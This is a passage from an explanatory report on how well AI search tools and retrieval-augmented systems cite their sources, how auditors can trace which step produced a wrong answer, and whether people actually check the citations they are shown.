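The last three labels make up the 11.0%. For 4.1% of claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed. For the other 7.0%, the text the researchers retrieved didn't address the claim, though the claim may still be true.

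This test is more lenient than citation recall, because a claim passes if any page cited in the overview supports it. In the handbook answer, a sentence that cited the leave page would pass even if only the booking page supported it. A reader who opened only the link beside the sentence wouldn't find the support.

In 41.9% of overviews, the cited pages supported every claim. If unsupported claims were spread at random, that figure would be about 22% for overviews of 13 claims each (0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22), so the unsupported claims are concentrated in some of the overviews. In 2.7% of overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims.

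### Errors in the audit itself

Two people checked the first stage on 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six. In the paper's NFL example, the overview listed ESPN first among the channels, but none of the 13 extracted claims mentions it. The 11.0% figure excludes all such missed facts.

For the second stage, two people relabelled 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98. The other two verdicts were too generous. Twenty is a small sample for the "clear" label, which covers most of the claims. If one in 20 of those claims were unsupported, the overall rate would rise by about four points. The perfect result for the "omitted" label is also hard to interpret. The two people reread the pages the model had listed as relevant, but the model had been told to list none for an omitted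 claim, so it's unclear what they read.

Other problems made the overviews look worse than they were. The researchers didn't collect posts and videos from social media, which account for about 14% of the citations. If those had supported every contradicted or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the overall rate of such claims would have been about 5.3%. That estimate is too generous, since another cited page could still contradict a claim that a video supports. Weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers saved the pages, which is the main reason only 48% of claims in the climate category had support.

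### Reputable sources and unsupported claims

Xu and colleagues also scored the cited sites from 0 to 1, using a scale that combines expert and crowd ratings of news sites. The cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. (A measure based on links between news sites showed no significant difference.)

But Xu and colleagues found that source quality and claim support were largely independent. Sites cited about sports averaged 0.75 for quality and sites cited about technology 0.63, yet support in both topics was close to the overall average, excluding live information. This makes sense because a model can add a detail that a reputable page lacks, or copy a poor page exactly.

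Health claims had the most support, at 94.8%. Half of the searches were about sports because the sample came from trending topics, so the average could differ for everyday searches.

An auditor can't easily go back to an overview that contained an error, so someone has to save the overview and the pages it cites the day it appears. When the same search produced overviews on two different dates, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages was identical in 0.24%.

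### News, medicine and law

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a more basic test by researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

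Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) reports that more than 60% of the AI search engines' answers were wholly or partly wrong. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, according to Futurism. Researchers scored the answers by hand, according to *AI search engines are mostly wrong*.

This test measures whether a tool can identify where a text came from, so a tool can fail it while citing a page that supports every word. Some tools cited copies of an article on other sites, which a reader can still use to check a quotation. Other tools invented links, which give the reader nothing to check. The tools seldom declined to answer when they couldn't find the article.

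Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured support in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their automated system, SourceCheckup, judged about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions, and doctors' independent assessments backed up the results. Between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Counting whole responses can give a much higher failure rate than counting statements. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, but nearly half of the responses had at least one such statement.

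Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three RAG tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. They chose just over 200 questions in advance and reviewed every answer themselves. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17–33% of the questions.

A tool can keep this rate low by giving incomplete answers. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer, missed the point or cited nothing for its main claims on more than 60% of the questions. Lexis+ AI, the best performer, answered 65% of them accurately.

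LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named and linked to a real case in which another judge had written the opinion. They ran the tests in the first half of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of the tool soon afterwards.

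### Research agents that write long reports

An agent writing a report may read dozens of pages and cite many of them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports on questions from a set of 130. A program extracted the sentences each citation applied to and fetched the cited page. The researchers then tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claims in those sentences. A language model made the last two judgments, after the researchers had calibrated it by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts.

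For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and 81–96% of pages were on topic, but only 39–77% of citations supported the claims they were attached to. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest and GPT-5 Mini lowest. Someone who opens a link in one of these reports will usually find a working page about the right subject, and could easily stop without checking whether it supports the claim.

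More searching made the citations worse. When the limit on an agent's tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model with too much material mixes up which fact came from which page.

The scoring rules may explain part of the drop. When several sentences in a row had no citation, the program applied the next citation to all of them. Reports with less frequent citations would score worse even if every citation were right for its own sentence. The researchers also judged each page separately, so two pages that supported a sentence only in combination would both fail. The topic test used only the first 5,000 characters of a page. If the fact test had the same limit, it would have missed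 any supporting text further down.

Other tests of research agents have produced quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* gives results from DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. On that benchmark's own measure of citation accuracy, OpenAI's Deep Research scored 78% and Claude with search scored 94%. On another benchmark, of 100 tasks resembling real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests.

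### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Liu and colleagues ran the first large audit of this kind in early 2023. Thirty-four crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test assessed four AI search engines, with 1,450 queries per engine. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity.

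The 89% for AI Overviews is much higher than Liu and colleagues' figure. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the two studies counted different things. For example, the first sentence of the NFL overview gave the dates and city of the draft and then its venues. Xu and colleagues' model split this sentence into two claims. If the cited pages had confirmed the dates and city but not the venues, the overview would have scored one out of two. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the whole sentence would have failed. Their rules also required support from the sentence's own citations, rather than from any page cited in the answer.

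| Study | What it counted | What counted as a failure | Who judged | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Atomic claims | No cited page supports the claim, or a page conflicts with it | Language model | 11 |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Answers naming a news article | Any part of the answer is wrong | Researchers | Over 60 |
| Wu, Wu and colleagues | Whole responses | The cited sources don't fully support the response | Automated system | 50–90 |
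| Magesh and colleagues | Whole responses | The response has a false statement or a citation that doesn't support it | Researchers | 17–33 |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of a claim and a citation | The page doesn't support the facts | Language model | 23–61 (11 closed models) |
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences | The sentence's own citations don't fully support it | Crowd workers | 48.5 |

Even the two studies that counted whole responses used different rules. The medical study failed a response if any statement in it lacked support. The legal study classed correct responses without citations as incomplete, so its 17–33% figure excludes them.

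The choice of questions affects the measured support rate as much as the scoring rules do. In Liu and colleagues' audit, citations supported 63.4% of sentences in responses to Google queries that had a short factual answer, but 44.3% in responses to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The engines, judges and scoring were the same, so the 19-point gap came from the questions.

Xu and colleagues write that SourceCheckup found 50–90% of statements lacked full support, but that figure is for whole responses. The error makes AI Overviews look better by comparison than they should, since 58% of whole overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

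Comparisons within a single study are safer. Onweller and colleagues gave every model the same instructions and judge, so the gap between 77% and 39% is good evidence that models differ. Some caution is still needed, because some models failed to produce a cited report on up to a sixth of the questions.

### How often automated judges disagree with people

Xu and colleagues' model agreed with people on 98 of 100 verdicts, which is unusually high. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5 mini judge on 50 sentences from a research agent. The judge and the human annotators chose from the same six labels, such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations", and agreed 76% of the time.

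The annotators also disagreed with one another. Before a third person settled their disputes, pairs of annotators scored 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.62 against the settled labels, somewhat worse than a second person would have done. Liu and colleagues' crowd workers, who faced simpler choices, agreed with each other more than 82% of the time.

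Hirsch and colleagues' task was harder because the people and the judge had to search everything the agent had read. In the AI Overviews audit, people reviewed only the pages the model had picked out, so they were less likely to notice evidence it had missed.

A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate percentage, either. Let u be the true share of unsupported claims, s the share of those that the judge flags, and f the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. The rate it reports is then

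r = s × u + f × (1 − u), which gives u = (r − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a judge marks 11% of claims as unsupported. If it catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, the true rate of unsupported claims is 8%. If it catches only 60% and wrongly flags 1%, the true rate is 17%. In either case, the judge would agree with people on more than 92% of claims.

The direction of the error also varies. The judge in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* was usually too generous, and the one in the ExpertQA study too harsh. Auditors therefore need to estimate s and f from enough labelled examples of the kind of text they are auditing.

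### What a support check misses

Even a perfect judge would miss some errors, because a support check covers only what an answer states and what its cited pages contain.

A citation check can miss context that the answer leaves out. Suppose the handbook lets staff carry over five unused days *with a manager's approval*. The sentence "The handbook allows staff to carry over five days" would probably pass, but someone who relied on it could lose the days. Research agents can lose context earlier, when they save a short extract from a page. Hirsch and colleagues compared such extracts with the full documents and found that the source document did not support 3.8% of them in one agent and 6.4% in another. A later check that uses only the extract can't detect this.

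An answer can also pass a citation check without addressing the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its citations were accurate but its answer was little use. In Liu and colleagues' audit, Bing Chat had the highest citation precision of the four engines and the lowest ratings for usefulness.

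Wrong inferences from true passages are harder to catch. The claim that the 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. rested on one page that gave that time for the 2025 ceremony and another that gave the usual length. Xu and colleagues' model labelled the claim "vague", which counts as supported. Their method also skips some inferences, because its instructions for extracting claims exclude advice and recommendations. If an overview described two medicines correctly and then advised taking them together, the audit would check the descriptions but not the advice.

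Magesh and colleagues found a more serious example in a trial run before their main study. Lexis+ AI explained the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, from the 1992 case *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, as if it were current law, although the US Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The tool cited a later case that no court had overturned, so a lawyer who opened the link would have found a real case, still marked as valid, that described the test.

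Sometimes the source is wrong, like the old leave page. Xu and colleagues' scheme detects a false source only if another cited page contradicts it. Magesh and colleagues could catch outdated law because they compared answers with the law itself, but that required legally trained reviewers and a separate source they could trust.

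## Whether an auditor can find the step that failed

An auditor who finds a wrong answer has to decide what to repair. Supporters of supplying sources before the model answers argue that a saved copy of the passages makes this easy. It did in the stadium case, but that path contained only two facts.

### Five questions about one wrong answer

Suppose human resources confirms that the handbook system's answer of 20 days is wrong. An auditor can ask five questions in order.

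| Question | Where to look | Repair if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the corpus contain a page with the right figure? | The documents | Correct or add the page, then rebuild the index |
| Did that page reach the model? | The search results and the saved prompt | Change how the system splits, searches, ranks or trims the text |
| Did the passages contain enough to answer? | The saved prompt | Find the missing text, or have the system decline |
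| Did the model read them correctly? | The prompt and the answer | Change the instructions or the model |
| Did the answer cite the passage that supports it? | The answer and its citations | Reassign the citation |

The auditor should start at the first "no", because early errors cause later ones, as Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. If the corpus holds only the old leave page, the diagnosis ends at the first question, and the repair is to correct the page. But the auditor needs human resources to discover that the page is out of date, because nothing in the system's own record shows it.

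Now suppose the corpus also holds the January memo that raised the allowance to 25 days, but the memo never reached the prompt. The fault could lie in another step, such as splitting documents into passages, even though the search appears to have failed. Leung and colleagues describe a system that failed to explain why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The system had separated the passage with the explanation from the sentence that named the Philippines. The passage said only "the country", so the search scored it as irrelevant. Letting neighbouring passages overlap might fix that.

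In another of their examples, the question was which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence. The search found the passage about the eight-year sentence, but the second model, which reorders the results, ranked it too low to pass on. The system then named the defendant with the four-year sentence. An auditor can't distinguish this failure from the one in the typhoon example with only the final prompt, and would need the search results from before and after the reordering.

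A system can select a passage but lose it before it reaches the model. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, examined the step that fits selected passages into a limited prompt. For 221 of 250 questions, the system had selected text containing the expected answer, but in 118 of those cases the text never reached the model. After they repaired this step, the text reached the model in all 221 cases. A log of selected passages would not have shown the loss, so an auditor relying on it would have blamed the model for any resulting errors. The researchers counted only whether the text arrived, so the repair's effect on the answers is unknown.

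### Missing evidence and misread evidence

The third question in the table needs a definition of "enough", and *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides one. The text given to the model is sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in that text.

Unlike Rashkin and colleagues' attribution test, which starts from a finished statement, the sufficiency test needs no answer, so a system can apply it before the model writes anything. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

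The old leave page is also sufficient, because it gives a plausible answer and the definition doesn't require that answer to be true. If the prompt contains both the old page and the memo, the text is sufficient only if something in it, such as a date, shows which figure applies.

Relevance scores are a poor substitute for this test. In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt a system that scores retrieved passages before using them. On 40 questions about religion, the scorer usually approved at least one passage, but the system answered only 5% of the questions correctly. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were on topic but lacked the answer. In the nine cases Yalavarthi examined closely, the scorer responded mostly to matching names.

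Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult examples by hand, 63 as having sufficient text and 52 as not. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of their labels. The table gives the percentage of questions that four models from 2024 answered wrongly or declined to answer.

| Model | Sufficient text: wrong | Sufficient text: declined | Insufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
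| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 1.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 11.1 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4 | 3.2 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

If the model had sufficient text and still answered wrongly, it usually misread the text or combined parts of it incorrectly, so a better search won't help. A wrong answer from insufficient text involves two faults, because the evidence was missing and the model answered when it should have declined. Each question here counts for nearly two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

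Supplying text also made models decline less often. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is the intended benefit of retrieval, since the models could answer more questions. But it also means that when a search fails, the model often gives a confident wrong answer instead of a refusal that would have alerted the user.

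Retrieving more passages can supply missing evidence, but it can also cause misreading. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that better retrieval did not reliably improve answers, so an auditor who changes the search has to repeat the fourth check as well.

### What to store for a later diagnosis

An employee may dispute an answer weeks after the system gave it. To work through the five questions, an auditor will then need records made when the system answered.

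| What to store | What it lets the auditor settle |
|---|---|
| The user's question and every search query the system wrote | Whether the system searched for the right thing |
| The search results before and after reordering | Where a passage dropped out |
| The passages exactly as the model saw them | Whether the evidence arrived, and in what form |
| The version of each source document | Whether the source has changed since |
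| The full prompt, with its instructions | Whether the instructions contributed to the error |
| The model's version and settings | Which model produced the answer |

A live web link is a much weaker record, because the page may have changed since the system used it. Suppose the leave page says 20 days on Friday, the system repeats that figure in an answer, and human resources corrects the page to 25 on Monday. An auditor who follows the link on Tuesday would naturally conclude that the model misread the page. Someone may then spend a week adjusting the model, although the error was in the source.

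For this reason, the standard that Ozturk and Aydiner propose requires the auditor to recover the exact version of the page the system used, and doesn't accept a current replacement as evidence. The auditor must confirm the version with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. A separate test checks whether rerunning the old search selects the same passages. This requires a copy of the old corpus and index, and the old search settings.

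Rerunning the language model is less informative, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a 2025 experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at the setting meant to remove randomness, produced 80 different outputs. If Friday's prompt first produced "20 days" and produces "25 days" when rerun on Tuesday, the rerun doesn't explain the first answer.

The stored text should also stay close to the original. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system for tax documents that keeps a document identifier and page range with each of its 10,491 passages. The system searches text extracted from the documents rather than summaries written by a model, which could drop a qualification before the search begins. But it rewrites each table row as a sentence, so an auditor would still need the original page to catch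 a conversion error.

A saved record may not be usable. Ozturk and Aydiner checked one real record from their own company's system. Its digital signature was valid, but it failed three of the other five checks, including the one on the integrity of its contents, and two produced no result. They haven't yet tested whether anyone can recover the evidence for an old answer after an update.

The researchers also tried to automate parts of the diagnosis, with poor results. A score based on shared words was higher on average for claims the evidence contradicted (0.89) than for claims it supported (0.78). A contradicted claim can score high because changing "20 days" to "25 days" leaves nearly every word in place. A second program, which compared numbers, dates and names, caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in a constructed test. On answers from a live system, however, its main version caught only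 33 of 59 invented answers and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 sound ones.

The researchers also tried storing each source's knowledge in a small set of trained weights and applying one set per question. In principle, this would limit the added knowledge behind each answer to one source, but the system answered none of the 15 test questions correctly.

### Asking users which step failed

People can help identify the step that failed. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues paid crowdworkers to talk to chatbots that searched the internet. After each reply, the worker chose one of four verdicts: the chatbot needed a better search query, it should have relied more on the relevant results, something else was wrong, or the reply was good. Workers who found a fault then supplied a better query, picked out the relevant search result or wrote a better reply. The chatbot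 had to use that correction on its next turn.

In the first batch of training conversations, workers found fault with 18,655 of 38,523 replies. They blamed the search query for 28% of the faulty replies, the use of the search results for 37% and something else for 35%.

The corrections were useful for training. The chatbot SeeKeR writes out the relevant fact before its reply, as in the design by Adolphs and colleagues. Workers rated 49.3% of its replies as good at first, 52.2% after training on better replies and 56.7% after training on corrections to individual steps. The share of replies with a poor search query fell from 11.9% to 8.6% after training on step corrections, but only to 11.1% after training on better replies. The advantage of step corrections was smaller for BlenderBot 2, which had no separate step for writing out the fact. Workers rated 42.0% of its replies as good after training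 on step corrections, compared with 40.3% after training on better replies.

The models had about three billion parameters, and the experiment tested whether the labels helped training, which is less demanding than testing whether they were accurate. Nobody checked whether the workers had blamed the right step. As Xu, Ung and colleagues describe the procedure, workers saw the search results only after they had blamed the chatbot's use of them, so a worker could easily have blamed the chatbot for ignoring a result that the search never returned.

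### Right answers from conflicting sources

An audit that starts only after a complaint will miss faults that haven't yet produced a wrong answer. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, look for such faults by examining the corpus, the retrieved text and the answer separately.

For the corpus, a model extracts triples such as (full-time staff, annual leave, 20 days). If another document gives the same entity and relation with a different value, the program flags the pair and names both documents. The corpus score is

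consistency = 1 − (conflicting pairs / all pairs),

where a pair is one entity with one relation. In a test corpus of ten documents, five of them with planted errors, the program flagged 58 of 882 pairs, for a score of 0.93.

If the memo were also in the corpus, this check would find the old leave page before any employee asked about leave. It would miss the page if no other document disagreed with it. It could also miss the conflict if the memo used the term "holiday allowance", because the program compares wording after only minor clean-up. The extraction step also loses some facts, recovering 34 of 40 in a sample.

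González and Díaz tested the system on the same 25 questions with four versions of the corpus. With the planted errors present, the system correctly gave the height of the mountain Aconcagua as 6,961 metres, although the retrieved text also contained the figure 6,400. An auditor who checked only the answer would have found nothing wrong. A judging model scored the answer's consistency with the retrieved text at 0.41 out of 1 and flagged the conflicting figure, so a maintainer could fix the document before it misled anyone.

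An auditor could not have spotted the problem from the search scores, because a false height for Aconcagua is as relevant to the question as the true one. Passages from this corpus matched the questions more closely on average (0.884) than passages from the other three, yet the answers based on them had the lowest consistency (0.878). The evidence comes from small, artificial collections and one run per question. The same model wrote and judged the answers, and nobody has measured how often its consistency scores are wrong.

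### When there is no single faulty step

Finding the failed step is harder when an agent runs several searches, each depending on the last. In these cases, if the evidence was insufficient, *Doctor-RAG* (2026) also checks whether at least one search query was sensible. If so, the search tool failed. If every query rested on a false assumption, such as that a full-time employee was a contractor, the agent's earlier reasoning was at fault.

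Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, measured how well automated methods find an error in an agent's search. They planted an error at one step, let the agent continue, and kept the cases where its final answer was wrong. They then gave the methods the correct final answer and asked them to identify the step with the planted error.

One method looked for the earliest step whose evidence lacked the words of the correct answer. It found 91% of the faults planted at the first step and none of those at the second or third. But it chose the first step in 96% of all cases, so the 91% is little evidence that it can locate faults. Two other methods found 25–48% of the faults at the later steps, compared with about 33% for picking one of the three steps at random. One used a language model to read the whole record, and the other repaired one step at a time and checked whether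 the answer became correct.

Those faults, such as empty or irrelevant search results, were fairly easy to see. In a second test, the researchers changed one fact in a relevant passage. When the change was at the second step, the language model found it in 49% of 51 cases and the repair method found it in 59%. The difference could be due to chance.

Another version of the repair method let the agent redo every step after the repaired one, and it found only 14% of the failed steps. This is likely because restarting from the first step also replaces a faulty second step, so the answer becomes correct and the method wrongly identifies the first step as the one that failed. An auditor who reruns a whole search and gets the right answer can make the same mistake. The study didn't test human auditors, who might do better, particularly if they can ask the people who maintain the documents.

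A model may also fill a gap in the passages from memory, as with the prime minister's party in the Canberra example. If the remembered fact is wrong, an auditor can't find where it came from by reading the passages. Tests that remove or alter a source can narrow down the error's origin, with the limits described earlier.

A model can also answer correctly when the source text is insufficient, so an auditor may miss the problem. On the benchmarks Joren and colleagues used, leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. The models probably answered many of these from memory, though some questions needed only a yes or no and could be guessed. The researchers also reviewed wrong answers given when the text seemed sufficient, and found the cause hard to determine in a substantial number of cases.

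Even with complete records, an auditor can't always trace an error to a single failed step, because more than one diagnosis can be correct. Suppose the prompt contained both the old leave page and the dated memo, and the model answered 20 days. Withdrawing the old page would have prevented the error, and so might a search that favours recent documents or an instruction to follow the latest date. Withdrawing the page is probably the best repair for the company, because it also protects employees who read the handbook without using the system.

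## Whether people check the sources, and whether checking helps

People trace an error only after someone suspects the answer. An employee who opens the leave page can see that staff may carry over five unused days, not the ten in the sample answer, and much of the case for showing sources depends on people checking in this way. For the check to help, the employee has to open the page, spend time reading it and judge the answer better as a result. Researchers have measured all three, and they often find a good result on one without good results on the others.

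### How often people open a source

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link cited in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

That comparison can't show that the summaries caused the difference, because Google adds them to some kinds of search more than others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", but 18% of searches overall.

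*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoided this problem with a field experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension deleted AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used Google's conversational AI Mode.

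On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who didn't, so the overviews cut these clicks by 38%. They also raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, which supports the conclusion that the overviews caused the drop. Agarwal and Sen later put the drop in clicks at 39.8%.

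Most of the lost clicks were probably attempts to find an answer rather than check one, because someone who sees no summary has to open a page to get an answer. Clicks on an overview's own citations are closer to checking, and they made up about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with an overview, people opened a citation about three times in every hundred such searches.

People click more when a researcher has given them a task. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions online with help from an AI system. When sources were available, they opened at least one 26% of the time, though 189 people never opened any and 45 did so every time. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud as they worked, and the rate was 64%. An employee working alone probably behaves more like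 the people in the online experiment, or like Google's users.

### Citations that raise trust unread

Citations may affect how much people trust an answer even if they rarely open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The system added the citations post hoc, by searching Google for the finished answer. For 87 people, it replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions.

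Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. This overstates how much they read, because holding the mouse over a citation number to display the web address counted as a check, even if they didn't open the page.

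People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust when people check, but it may reflect who chose to check and when, since someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source. The researchers' own theory, which treats trust as a willingness to leave something unmonitored, predicts that people will check more when they trust less. Each answer received only one rating, so the data can't show whether doubt led to the check or resulted from it.

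The same problem affects another of their results. Trust averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations people had checked and 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people noticed that the web addresses had nothing to do with the question, or perhaps those who looked were suspicious from the start. To find out, researchers would have to decide at random who checks the citations.

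### Reading passages or reading an explanation

In an early controlled experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing people evidence improves their judgement. They had 80 crowdworkers each judge whether 20 claims were true. Half of the claims were false, and their writers had tried to make them hard to judge.

The researchers split the workers into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and the third saw a verdict and short explanation that GPT-3.5 generated from those passages. The fourth saw both the passages and the explanation, with citations linking the two. The fifth saw arguments GPT-3.5 generated for and against each claim.

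Workers with no help judged 59% of the claims correctly. The passages raised this to 73% and the explanations to 74%. Reading an explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 for the passages.

These averages hide what happened when GPT-3.5 was wrong.

| What workers saw | Correct when the explanation was right (%) | Correct when the explanation was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
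| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Arguments for and against | 73 | 56 |

The rows for groups that didn't see the explanation split the claims the same way, so they show how hard those claims were without it. Workers who saw a wrong explanation judged claims less accurately than workers who had no help. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, so a worker who copied them all would have scored slightly higher than the 74% that workers achieved.

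Workers who had both the passages and an explanation saw something close to a grounded answer with citations. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, about as long as workers who had only the passages, so they seem to have read the evidence. When the explanation was wrong, they judged 43% of the claims correctly, compared with 54% for workers who had only the passages. With 16 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that adding a written answer to the sources helps people notice when the answer is wrong.

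Showing arguments on both sides reduced the harm from wrong explanations but also lost much of the benefit of right ones. GPT-3.5 could write a good argument for a false claim. For example, when asked to support the claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, it wrote that he does, although he ranks fifth.

When workers who saw only an explanation caught its error, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 was given the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It labeled the claim false, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial in the Bronx. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give readers fewer signs that an answer is wrong.

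### What links add to an answer

Si and colleagues put the passages on the screen, but most products show links that people have to open. Kim and colleagues tested such links. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers invented an AI system called Theta, which answered half the questions correctly. They randomly varied whether its answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate.

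| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right (%) | Participants correct when Theta was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Links | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Explanations made people follow Theta more, whether or not it was right, much as in the earlier experiment. Links alone helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit when Theta was wrong.

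The best format therefore depends on how often the system is right. If p is the share of its answers that are right, participants' expected accuracy is

explanation and links: 79.9p + 23.1(1 − p)

links alone: 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 0.57. If a system is right more often than that, including an explanation will leave people with more correct beliefs overall, assuming they treat the system as they treated Theta. Links alone may be better for a company that wants employees to report errors in its handbook, because people caught more of the wrong answers when they had only links.

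People were right 60.1% of the time when they opened a link, and 49.2% of the time when links were available but they opened none. They took 2.11 minutes when they opened a link and 1.08 when they didn't. As in Ding and colleagues' study, people chose whether to check, and careful people may both open more links and answer better. The figures in the table avoid this problem because people were randomly assigned to see links or not. They show that offering good links helps, but not how much of the help comes from opening them. Several participants wrote that just having links made an answer more credible.

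People often answered incorrectly even after opening a good source. When Theta was wrong and people opened a link, they still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

Contradictions helped slightly here too. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes", then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the contradictory answers 69.7% of the time and with the other wrong answers 83.3% of the time.

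### When a warning replaces a check

A system could try to direct people's checking by showing where its answer is uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people who did not have medical jobs. Each participant answered eight medical questions, each shown with an AI answer, and half of the AI answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the AI answer or search the web before deciding.

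There were four groups of 48 people. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

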